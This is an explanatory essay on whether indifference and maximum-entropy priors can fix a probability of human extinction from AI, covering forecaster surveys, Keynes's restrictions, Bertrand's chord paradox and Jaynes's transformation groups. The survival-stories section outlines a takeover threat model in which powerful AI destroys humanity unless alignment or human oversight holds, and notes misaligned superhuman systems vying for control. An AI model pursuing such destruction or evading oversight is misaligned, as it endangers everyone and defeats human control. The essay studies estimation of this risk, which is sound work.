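# Indifference and maximum-entropy priors as grounds for the probability of unprecedented risks

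## Three usual grounds for a risk probability, and a possible fourth

An ignorance prior is a probability that a formal rule assigns to an event, assuming nobody has relevant information about it. The best-known such rule is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have argued over these rules since the early nineteenth century, mostly using dice, coins and urns as examples.

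The argument matters in practice for dangers without precedent, such as human extinction, because there are no past cases to count as insurers count car crashes. The probability of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI extinction) is much disputed, with published estimates running from well below 1% to well above 50%. A rule that derived a probability from ignorance alone would offer a way past that dispute, if that probability could be trusted. To judge whether it could, it helps to know what people usually base such probabilities on.

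### Induction, deduction and judgment

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write that there are "basically only three known ways" for a forecaster to convince a skeptic of a probability: inductive, deductive and subjective. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a probability used to make policy needs a justification that a skeptic could follow. They do not object to forecasting human extinction from AI as an academic exercise.

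The inductive ground is past frequency, as in car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the accident record of similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and can narrow this group, called a reference class, by age or type of car. No reference class is uniquely correct, but for car accidents the choice matters little, since Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might change the estimate by 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider induction inadequate here because none of these cases bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would then lose control of it.

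The deductive ground is a model of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is asteroid impact, which in fact mixes deduction with induction. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, give the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. Together, the two results yield a probability of global catastrophe. So an unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability, and lack of precedent alone does not force anyone to use ignorance priors. Narayanan and Kapoor object that in the case of AI, the unknowns concern technological progress and governance, for which no comparable model exists. Some researchers have estimated the computing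 power that human-level AI would need from the computing power of the brain, but this rests on much weaker assumptions and does not address loss of control.

That leaves the subjective ground, expert judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's judgment still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling the result subjective only excuses the forecaster from showing that basis.

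A good track record might make up for the missing explanation, as it does in forecasting elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor of 1%, even for an event whose true chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that F is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score (both are standard ways of scoring forecasts against outcomes). The argument is strong for tiny probabilities and weaker for large ones. By their own scaling, the number of forecasts needed grows with the fourth power of one over the floor for the logarithmic rule and with the sixth power for the Brier score,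 so a floor of 10% could be detected after roughly ten thousand forecasts under the first or a million under the second. Their simpler point, that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to an event so unlike an election, applies at any probability.

### The forecasters' numbers

The figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record at predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds, and the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least a hundred times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.

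These numbers are now four years old and of historical interest. The institute's follow-up, summarised in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, picked 22 participants who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the survey's results.

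The most recent panel figures also concern a wider event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about this event in May and June 2026 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). In September it put a similar question to four leading AI models and took the median of their answers (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers gave the 2023 survey question to 241 language models.

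| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | late 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | median 3%, quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | late 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | median 0.38%, quartiles about 0% and 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
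| The institute's expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 5% |
| Four leading AI models | September 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | median 12.3% |
| 241 language models | 2026 | extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no date | 10% |

Only the tournament rows concern AI extinction itself. Extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, so the panel's median member could consistently give it a probability of at most 5%, and possibly far less. For 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters are therefore reasoning from some view of what causes the risk, but agreeing that faster progress increases it does little to establish how large it is.

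Individual researchers give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50% without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes the second remark with approval in *The problem with P(doom)*.

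### What a prior does

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of human extinction from AI mostly reflect the forecasters' priors, because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind.

Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup. An onlooker's credence that it shows a six is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, also called a subjective probability. The onlooker needs a list of what could have happened, of which exactly one item is true, and such a list is a partition. The six faces form a partition. So do "six" and "not six". Credences over a partition must add up to 1. The prior is the credence before a given body of evidence comes in, here 1/6 for a six. Then somebody peeks and truthfully reports an even number. Updating means replacing the prior with the probability conditional on the report:

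$$P(\text{six}\mid\text{even})=\frac{P(\text{six and even})}{P(\text{even})}=\frac{1/6}{3/6}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The axioms of probability determine the step from 1/6 to 1/3, but not the 1/6 itself. They leave the initial assignment open, apart from giving probability 1 to the whole set of possibilities and 0 to the empty set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains.

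That gap matters a great deal for AI extinction. Two people might start at the tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, and both learn something they agree is twice as probable if AI extinction is coming as if it is not. Updating doubles the odds, so one moves to about 5.8% and the other to about 0.76%. Both updated correctly, but one estimate is still more than seven times the other. Only much stronger evidence would bring the estimates close together, and such evidence may come late or never, because nobody could observe an extinction and then report it.

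### A rule in place of a forecaster

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as credences and update them in this way, disagree about priors. On the most permissive view, any prior that obeys the axioms is rational, so an onlooker who gives a six a credence of 1/2 for no reason has made no mistake. Objective Bayesians hold that evidence and formal rules together determine which credences are rational, often uniquely. An objective Bayesian who applied the principle of indifference to the six faces would say that the onlooker's credence should have been 1/6. For someone with partial knowledge, the rule of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known.

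An ignorance prior looks like a ground of its own because it needs neither a reference class of past cases nor a causal model. If the rule fixes the answer, it also removes the forecaster's discretion, the feature of subjective estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most. The result is still a credence, but it is meant to be the one that anyone with the same information ought to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes probability as a measure of how far evidence supports a claim from probability as one person's degree of confidence. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% is reporting confidence, whereas an objective Bayesian offers an ignorance prior as a statement about support, in the limiting case where the evidence favours no possibility over another.

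Narayanan and Kapoor do not discuss ignorance priors. They come closest with Sherlock Holmes, their fictional example of pure deduction. In *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect on a given night at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and nobody knows which. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the precise figure to Holmes's model of the suspect. But from that model Holmes knows only that the jewel is in one of the busts. To get a fraction, he also has to treat the busts as equally likely to hold it because he has no reason to prefer any of them, so his deduction already relies on an ignorance prior.

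The die has the same ambiguity. Long experience of dice, the physics of a tumbling symmetrical cube and the judgment of an expert gambler all give about 1/6 for a six. The principle of indifference also gives 1/6, so nobody can tell from the number whether it rests even partly on ignorance. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that people ever face alternatives about which they have no evidence at all, outside artificial examples. AI extinction is a better example because the other grounds are weak there, so the probability would have to rest on an ignorance prior alone.

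### Three tests

The rule's main attraction was that it removed discretion, and it keeps that attraction only if it fixes one number. If two people with the same information can both apply it correctly and arrive at 1% and 50%, somebody has to choose between the answers, and that choice needs a ground of its own. A rule that narrowed the range without reaching a single value could still be useful, but its users would have to explain how to choose a value within that range.

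Proof is too high a standard for deciding whether a skeptic could accept the rule, since Narayanan and Kapoor grant that even inductive and deductive estimates rest on basic assumptions that both sides must share. A fairer standard is whether someone who doubts that AI extinction is likely and someone who fears it would both agree to the rule before seeing the number it gives. People have long disagreed about the principle of indifference. Critics say it extracts information from ignorance. Defenders answer that any unequal assignment would claim knowledge that nobody has, so equal shares are the honest way to manage ignorance.

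The rule may not be distinct from frequencies, causal models and expert judgment, because every ignorance prior needs an input, at least a partition to spread the credence over. A die's six faces provide an obvious partition. There is no equally obvious list of the ways AI development could turn out, so someone has to write one. If the list comes from past technologies, the reference-class problem returns. If it comes from an expert's sense of which outcomes deserve a separate entry, a skeptic who rejects expert judgment has the same reason to reject the resulting probability.

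## The principle of indifference and the list of possible outcomes

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), based on a lecture he gave in 1795, Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of possible cases. The cases must be equally possible, by which he meant that we are "equally undecided about" them.

Laplace showed how much depends on that requirement by asking how probable at least one head is in two throws of a coin. He counted four cases (two heads, head then tail, tail then head, two tails), three of which contain a head, so his answer was 3/4. Jean d'Alembert, an older mathematician, had counted only three cases (head, tail then head, tail then tail), because a head on the first throw already settles the question. Giving these cases equal probability yields 2/3. Both lists are proper partitions.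 Laplace corrected d'Alembert by pointing out that a head on the first throw has probability 1/2 and each of the other two cases 1/4, which brings the answer back to 3/4. He had to know how coins behave to assign those probabilities, because they can't be derived from the list of cases alone.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that critics find Laplace's definition circular, because "equally possible" seems to mean "equally probable". The economist John Maynard Keynes avoided this circularity in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) by stating a rule for assigning probabilities instead of a definition of probability. He also gave the rule its present name, the principle of indifference, and made explicit that the equal probabilities it assigns are relative to what a person knows. He did not endorse the rule in this form. He warned immediately that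 it leads to contradictions, and spent most of a chapter on them.

The principle of indifference causes no trouble with dice because, as the philosopher of science John D. Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*, the physics of a vigorously rolled cube already makes the six faces equally probable. The principle keeps only one feature of this situation, the absence of a reason to favour any face, and applies it where nobody knows the process. Norton's example is a pair of coins on display. If somebody tossed them, the probability of one head and one tail is 1/2. If a collector laid them out to show both sides, it is 1. An onlooker who is indifferent between no heads, one head and two heads would assign it a probability of 1/3.

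### Alexander's reply to Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the attitude that every specific scenario is "pretty unlikely". He considered existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future that people imagine, but gave no numerical probability for it.

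The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He was unsure what Cowen's argument was, so he considered three versions of it. In one, extinction is only one of 100 possible futures, so its probability is 1%. Alexander answered with the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion, colonise Venus or kill everyone. With 100 entries on the list, the risk that they kill everyone comes out at 1%, and adding more entries could push it below 0.5% without making the ship any less dangerous. Alexander argued that this reasoning wrongly treats the entries as equally specific and equally likely. In one of his entries, the aliens' religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, which is a much more specific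 possibility than "the aliens want to study us".

Further on, Alexander wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example was the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He added that anyone who gives a different figure can't claim to be working from uncertainty alone and has to make a specific case. His own estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was 33%, not 50%, and he said he reached it after thinking about the question for a long time.

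The 50% rule also gives equal shares to the items on a list. The list has two items, the statement and its negation, and Alexander's objection to the 100 futures applies to it as well: nobody has shown that the two items are equally specific. Take three statements about the future:

- Superintelligent AI kills every human being.
- People build superintelligent AI and it never harms anyone.
- Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI.

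At most one of these statements can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Someone who has no idea about any of them and follows the 50% rule each time gives them probabilities that add up to 3/2. Suppose this person also thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if a given statement is true. Three tickets, one on each statement, cost $1.50 and pay back at most a dollar, so the buyer loses at least 50 cents whatever happens.

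Keynes made the same point with a book that nobody has seen, for which the principle gives probability 1/2 to each of red, black and blue. In his second contradiction, "it is red" and "it is a red book" both have probability 1/2, so anything red must certainly be a book. Similarly, someone who gives probability 1/2 both to AI killing more than 10% of people and to AI causing human extinction must be certain that any such catastrophe would kill everyone.

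A defender could reply that these people are not totally uncertain, since they know the statements exclude one another. Keynes considered this reply and thought it would limit the principle to cases where we know nothing about either the subject or what is said of it, making it useless in practice. The reply does work for the bloxor example, because nobody knows what "greeblic" means. For all anyone can tell, "not greeblic" might be the simpler idea, with its own short word in some other language. The two sides of the question look exactly alike, so 50% is at least coherent.

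Keynes discussed a similar example, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons assigned 1/2 to the statement "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because he thought no other probability was reasonable. Keynes asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of 1/2 for people who know no Arabic. He also suspected that the familiar word "positive" had influenced Jevons, and wondered whether Jevons would have given 1/2 to the statement that the coefficient is a perfect cube. Everybody understands the words in "AI kills every human being", and people who understand them know that many different futures would make the statement false.

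Alexander was therefore right about the 100 futures, but his reason also counts against assigning 50% to any statement whose meaning we know. Cowen is right that each specific scenario can be unlikely, but extinction can still be probable because many scenarios may end in it. If 100 scenarios have a probability of 1% each and 40 of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 40%.

### One event and five lists

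The same dispute took place on LessWrong, in the comments on a post titled *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*. One commenter argued that all bets are off once transformative AI arrives, so human survival deserves no special status and has a 50/50 chance. Another replied with two arguments built the same way. One was that if no number of survivors deserves special status, every number from zero to the population of an intergalactic civilisation is equally likely, so the chance of zero is almost nil. The other was that if each individual has a 50/50 chance, roughly half of humanity lives, and the chance that everybody dies is again almost nil. The second commenter called this reasoning bad and asked how it differed in structure from the first commenter's. The first commenter conceded that the choice of distribution always matters.

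The table puts these divisions beside the others, with today's population of about 8 billion in place of the intergalactic one.

| How the possibilities are divided | What gets equal shares | Probability of AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction happens or it does not | 2 outcomes | 1/2 |
| 100 scenarios, one of them AI extinction | 100 scenarios | 1/100 |
| By the number of survivors | every number from 0 to 8 billion | about 1 in 8 billion |
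| By who survives, with a fair coin toss for each person | every possible group of survivors | practically 0 |
| Four "survival stories" that must all fail | success and failure of each story in turn | 1/16 |

The person who assigns the probabilities in each row obeys the axioms of probability and can say, as honestly as the others, that there is no reason to favour any of the alternatives listed. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen regards it as settled that the principle of indifference does not fix probabilities uniquely.

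The two calculations about survivors differ in the same way as two ways of counting heads. With only two people in the world, equal shares for zero, one and two survivors give extinction a probability of 1/3, while a coin toss for each person gives 1/4. With *N* people the figures are

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{N}$$

For 8 billion people, the coin-toss probability of extinction is a decimal point followed by about 2.4 billion zeros before any other digit. The coin tosses also imply that the number of survivors would almost certainly be within a few hundred thousand of 4 billion. A person who started from complete ignorance would therefore end up nearly certain that AI will kill about half of humanity.

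### The survival stories

The last row comes from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. *AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

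They compare the situation to four coins, possibly biased, that humanity tosses one after another until one lands heads. The probability of destruction is the chance that every coin lands tails:

$$P(\text{destruction})=P(\text{1 fails})\times P(\text{2 fails}\mid\text{1 fails})\times P(\text{3 fails}\mid\text{1, 2 fail})\times P(\text{4 fails}\mid\text{1, 2, 3 fail})$$

A "moderate optimist" who gives each story a chance of one half gets 1/16, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues use those halves as an illustration and do not derive them from ignorance. They also consider a pessimist, who gives each story a 10% chance and gets about 66%, and a strong optimist, who gives each 90% and gets one in ten thousand. They argue that the risk is significant because of specific difficulties they find in each story. Someone who applied the principle of indifference to each story would get the moderate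 optimist's number without looking at any of those difficulties.

Even with the stories fixed, indifference gives more than one probability of destruction. Splitting the probability equally at each of the four stages gives 1/16. Treating the five outcomes (four ways to survive, and destruction) as equally likely gives 1/5. Giving each of the philosophers' two starting premises an even chance of being true gives 1/4. The five-outcome list counts outcomes the way d'Alembert counted coin throws. We can settle his case because we know how coins behave, but we have no such knowledge here.

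In a published commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. Many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, most with goals that conflict with ours, and each might stop the others from taking control. This outcome is neither a plateau nor alignment, and Cappelen and colleagues can count it as oversight only by using the word loosely, since no human has to be overseeing the systems. Overlooking a way to survive makes the risk estimate too high, so Dung treats the method as a source of upper bounds. Arguments that list ways to be destroyed can overlook some of those ways, which makes their estimates too low, so he treats them as a source of lower bounds and proposes using both methods.

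Dung rejects the obvious fix of adding a fifth story that covers every other way to survive, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios that nobody has thought of. The principle of indifference would give the fifth story a probability of one half, like the others. That would lower the risk from 1/16 to 1/32 even though the analyst had learned nothing new about AI.

### Keynes's repair

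Suppose we know nothing about the area or population of any country. Keynes pointed out that, by the principle of indifference, a man is then as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But by the same principle, he is equally likely to live in the British Isles and in France. Keynes found it implausible that the number of names we know for parts of a region could be evidence about how many people live there.

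Keynes proposed two restrictions on the principle. The first is that the relevant evidence must bear on every alternative in the same way. Applying this restriction requires judging which known differences between the alternatives are irrelevant, and Keynes admitted that there is no mechanical rule for making these judgments. When we draw a ball by hand from an urn of black and white balls, we treat colour as irrelevant to which ball comes out. If we drew with a magnet, and knew that the black balls were iron and the white ones tin, colour would matter a great deal.

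The second restriction is that the alternatives must all have the same form, such as "the die shows face *x*", and must not be known to be divisible. An alternative is divisible if it amounts to "one or the other" of two smaller alternatives that have that same form, exclude each other and are both possible on the evidence. Keynes allowed the principle only where we know of no such division. A six is not divisible in this sense. We can split it into "a six while it is raining" and "a six while it is dry", but those do not have the required form. Without the requirement of the same form, every alternative would be divisible, because any statement can be split in this way.

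A list of possible countries of residence passes the test if no country on it contains two others. The six busts of Napoleon in the Sherlock Holmes story also pass, because no bust can be divided into two busts. "Red" and "not red" fail as the possible colours of the book, because "not red" divides into black, blue and the other colours. Keynes concluded that the principle never applies to a statement and its negation, so it can't be used to assign a probability of 1/2 to extinction from AI. Continuous quantities in their simple form also fail, because every interval contains smaller intervals.

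The restrictions also rule out one of the two calculations about survivors. Keynes discussed an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. One could treat every proportion as equally probable, or every arrangement, meaning every way of assigning a colour to each ball. With four balls, half can be black in six ways but a quarter in only four, so our evidence does not bear on the two proportions alike. Keynes therefore accepted only the arrangements as equally probable. If we replace balls with people and colour with survival, we can no longer give each number of survivors the same probability, and we are left with an independent coin toss for each person.

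That result is hard to accept for AI. As Keynes noted, someone who assumes equally probable arrangements learns nothing about the remaining balls from the ones already drawn. A person who reasoned this way about AI could hear that 7 billion people had died and still give the next person an even chance of surviving. But whatever killed the 7 billion would probably threaten the rest. Under Keynes's first restriction, we can reject the coin tosses because the causes people share are relevant evidence. However, anyone who makes that judgment draws on beliefs about how AI might kill people, and has begun to build a causal model.

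### Whether AI futures have indivisible units

The remaining rows also fail, because Keynes's rule requires a list whose items can't be split further into items of the same kind. "AI kills everyone" divides into an engineered disease, a war and many other scenarios, and each of those divides again by date, place and method. Taking the survival stories one at a time means comparing each statement with its negation.

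Norton doubts that looking for the finest possible list of outcomes will help in general, because some subjects have no finest division and others have several that conflict. He shows the conflict with a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has chosen one square, and we do not know how. If the five rows are equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom each have probability 1/5, so the central column, which contains both, has probability at least 2/5. If the five columns are equally probable, the central column has probability 1/5.

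Keynes could count the 13 squares on the board and see that the rows contain different numbers of them. For AI, we can divide the possible outcomes in many ways, such as by whether alignment works, whether governments ban the research and how fast the technology improves, but we have no equivalent of the squares to count.

The principle of indifference does not give a usable probability of AI extinction even if the possible outcomes are complete histories of the world, each specified down to the last particle. Nobody could divide such histories further, but nobody can say what share of them ends in AI extinction either. Treating them as equally probable would also be a claim about how the world works, much like the claim that a die is fair. Anyone who could justify that claim and count the histories would have a causal model of the future and would not need the principle.

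In a review of Keynes's book, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) summarized its view that measurable probabilities are comparatively rare, occurring in games of chance and in textbook problems about drawing things from bags, but in few other cases. On that view, the principle assigns no number to the probability of human extinction from AI. Keynes could accept this because he held that many probabilities have no numerical value.

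## Bertrand's paradox and risks measured on a continuous scale

Keynes's restrictions exclude quantities that vary continuously, such as lengths, temperatures and probabilities, but scientists still use ignorance priors for them. They give equal probability to equal intervals, which statisticians call a uniform distribution. For someone who knows only that a bus will come within the next ten minutes, each minute has probability 1/10, each half-minute 1/20, and so on for finer divisions. This avoids the choice of partition that caused the trouble with the book covers and the survivors. But people still have to choose which quantity to spread the probability over, and most situations offer several.

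### A random chord and a factory of cubes

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. He asked how probable it is that a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) drawn at random is longer than a side of the triangle.

In a circle of radius $R$, a chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length $2\sqrt{R^2-d^2}$. The triangle's sides lie at distance $R/2$, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when $d$ is less than $R/2$. Bertrand found three ways to calculate the probability of this.

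If we spread the probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, which runs from 0 to $R$, the answer is 1/2, because half of the range lies below $R/2$. We could also spread it evenly over the area of the circle, since every point except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The long chords have their midpoints inside a smaller circle of radius $R/2$, which covers a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4. Or we could fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and spread the probability evenly over the chord's direction. The directions into the circle cover 180 degrees, and the chord is longer than a side when it runs inside the triangle's 60-degree corner, so the answer is 1/3.

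The three calculations apply indifference to different quantities: the distance, the square of the distance (which is proportional to the area), and an angle. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, so none of the answers was right or wrong.

Van Fraassen (1989), in his chapter *Indifference*, gives a simpler example. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. How probable is it that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 centimetre? Such a cube has faces smaller than 1 square centimetre, out of a possible 4, and a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a possible 8. Spreading the probability evenly over edge length, face area or volume gives

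$$P(\text{edge}<1)=\frac{1}{2},\qquad P(\text{area}<1)=\frac{1}{4},\qquad P(\text{volume}<1)=\frac{1}{8}$$

These three probabilities for the same event conflict because equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume. Cubes with edges between 1 and 2 centimetres take up half the range of lengths but seven-eighths of the range of volumes. We could also describe the cubes by any other power of the edge length, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Indifference over the $k$-th power gives $(1/2)^k$, so a suitable choice of $k$ produces any answer between 0 and 1.

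### The chance of extinction within a century

Suppose that AI has the same unknown chance of causing extinction each year. An ignorance prior spreads credence over the possible values of that chance. The credence in extinction is then the average of those values, weighted by the credence in each.

One natural choice is a uniform distribution over the probability that humanity survives the century. Its mean is 1/2, which puts the probability of AI extinction within a century at 50%.

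Another natural choice is a uniform distribution over the yearly probability of extinction, $h$. To survive a century, humanity has to survive a hundred years in a row, which has probability $(1-h)^{100}$. Averaged over all values of $h$, this comes to

$$\int_0^1(1-h)^{100}\,dh=\frac{1}{101}$$

Humanity therefore has a chance of just under 1% of surviving, and the probability of extinction is about 99%.

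Someone who thinks that the chance might be tiny, and has no idea how tiny, could use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios instead of equal intervals. If the century's extinction probability $q$ lies somewhere between one in a million and 1, there are six steps of a factor of ten, and each gets a credence of 1/6. The density of this distribution is $1/(q\ln 10^6)$, so the average is

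$$\int_{10^{-6}}^{1}q\cdot\frac{1}{q\,\ln 10^{6}}\,dq=\frac{1-10^{-6}}{\ln 10^{6}}\approx\frac{1}{13.8}\approx 7\%$$

The first two results conflict for the same reason as the answers about the cubes. A cube's volume is the third power of its edge length, and the century's survival probability is the hundredth power of the yearly one. The higher power makes the conflict much worse. Someone who is indifferent over the yearly probability has only 0.7% credence that humanity's chance of surviving the century is above 50%.

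The year is also an arbitrary unit. If the uniform distribution is over the extinction probability per decade, humanity has to survive ten periods in a century instead of a hundred, and its average chance of doing so is 1/11. If it is over the probability per day, the average chance is 1 in 36,526. In general, the average chance is $1/(n+1)$ for a century divided into $n$ periods.

| Quantity that gets an even spread | Probability of AI extinction within a century |
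|---|---|
| Survival probability for the century | 50% |
| Extinction probability per decade | 91% |
| Extinction probability per year | 99% |
| Extinction probability per day | 99.997% |
| Logarithm of the century's extinction probability, from one in a million to 1 | 7% |
| Logarithm of the century's survival probability, from one in a million to 1 | 93% |

The last two rows use the same rule with extinction and survival swapped. Both also depend on a floor of one in a million, which somebody has to choose. A floor of one in a thousand would raise the 7% to 14%, and a floor of one in a billion would lower it to 5%.

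Hardly anyone believes that the yearly probability of extinction is as likely to be above one half as below it. A defender of ignorance priors might dismiss the 99% for this reason. It is a good reason to reject the distribution, but it relies on knowledge of the world that someone with no relevant information would not have.

### Jaynes and the straws

The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question had a correct answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) explains that it is dangerous to be indifferent between events, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally possible. He proposed being indifferent between problems instead. If two problems leave a person in the same state of knowledge, that person must assign the same probabilities in both. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer is facing, how large the circle is or exactly where it lies.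 So if the question has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when we rotate, resize or shift the circle.

Jaynes pictured the random chord as a long straw tossed onto a circle on the floor. He looked for the probability density $f(r,\theta)$ of the chord's midpoint, where $r$ is the midpoint's distance from the centre and $\theta$ its direction. Rotating the circle should not change the density, so it can depend only on $r$.

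For the change of size, Jaynes considered a smaller circle inside the first one, with the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, so the probabilities for the two circles have to agree. They must also have the same form, because an observer who did not know the scale could not tell the two problems apart. These conditions leave only densities of the form

$$f(r)=\frac{q\,r^{\,q-2}}{2\pi R^{q}}$$

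where $q$ is any positive number. Under such a density, the midpoint lies within distance $r$ of the centre with probability $(r/R)^q$, and so the probability of a long chord is $(1/2)^q$. Setting $q=1$ gives the answer 1/2, and $q=2$ gives 1/4. No value of $q$ corresponds to the calculation with angles that gave 1/3. If the straws' crossing points were spread evenly in angle around one circle, they would not be spread evenly around a smaller circle inside it.

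Jaynes found the value of $q$ by shifting the circle. He considered a straw that crosses two overlapping circles of the same size. The straw makes a chord in each circle, and the two chords usually have different midpoints. All the straws with midpoints in a small region of the first circle have midpoints in a matching region of the second. Since these are the same straws, both regions must have the same probability. Jaynes showed that this holds for every region only if $q=1$, so the answer is 1/2.

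He then tested the result with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They stood and tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches across until 128 had landed on it. The chord lengths, sorted into ten groups, fitted the predicted distribution very closely.

Jaynes noted that two events can seem equally likely to an observer and still differ in how often they happen. He attributed the distribution of tossed straws to the tosser's limited skill, not to the observer's ignorance. To produce any other distribution, the tosser would need enough control to get different distributions on circles in slightly different places. A person who can barely hit the circle does not have that much control, so the tosses follow the symmetrical distribution. Similarly, he argued that the probabilities of poker hands do not depend on the original order of the deck, and that if they did, we would say nobody had shuffled it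 properly.

### Drory's darts and Shackel's two strategies

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, the physicist Alon Drory (2015) found that the same three symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. Drory argues that the straw-throwing did not confirm an abstract calculation, because Jaynes had built the calculation around straw-throwing from the start.

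Suppose someone throws darts, each with a straw that can turn around it, and turns each straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord the straw makes across the circle. If we shift the circle after a throw, the dart stays in place but becomes the midpoint of a different chord. With Jaynes's straws, the chord stayed on the same line and the midpoint moved. Invariance under shifting therefore requires the density of darts to be the same at every point, so $q=2$ and the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

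To get 1/3, Drory imagined a person who stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, and walks to the edge in the direction it points. There the person spins the needle again and draws a line along it. The resulting chord depends on two angles, which stay the same when the circle changes size. The question does not specify which way the person was facing at either spin, so the probability must be spread evenly over both angles, which gives 1/3.

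Drory stood a thin pointed stick upright at a random point on the edge of a circle and let it fall. This makes a chord directly, as tossing a straw does, and he used it to answer the argument that such directness makes straws more natural than thrown darts or spun needles. In 700 attempts the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these chords were longer than the side of the triangle. The expected number is 121 if the probability is 1/3 and about 182 if it is 1/2.

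Drory still finds Jaynes's method useful. It does not determine how the chord is drawn, but once someone has specified that, symmetry can lead to the right distribution in cases where it is hard to see what to be indifferent over.

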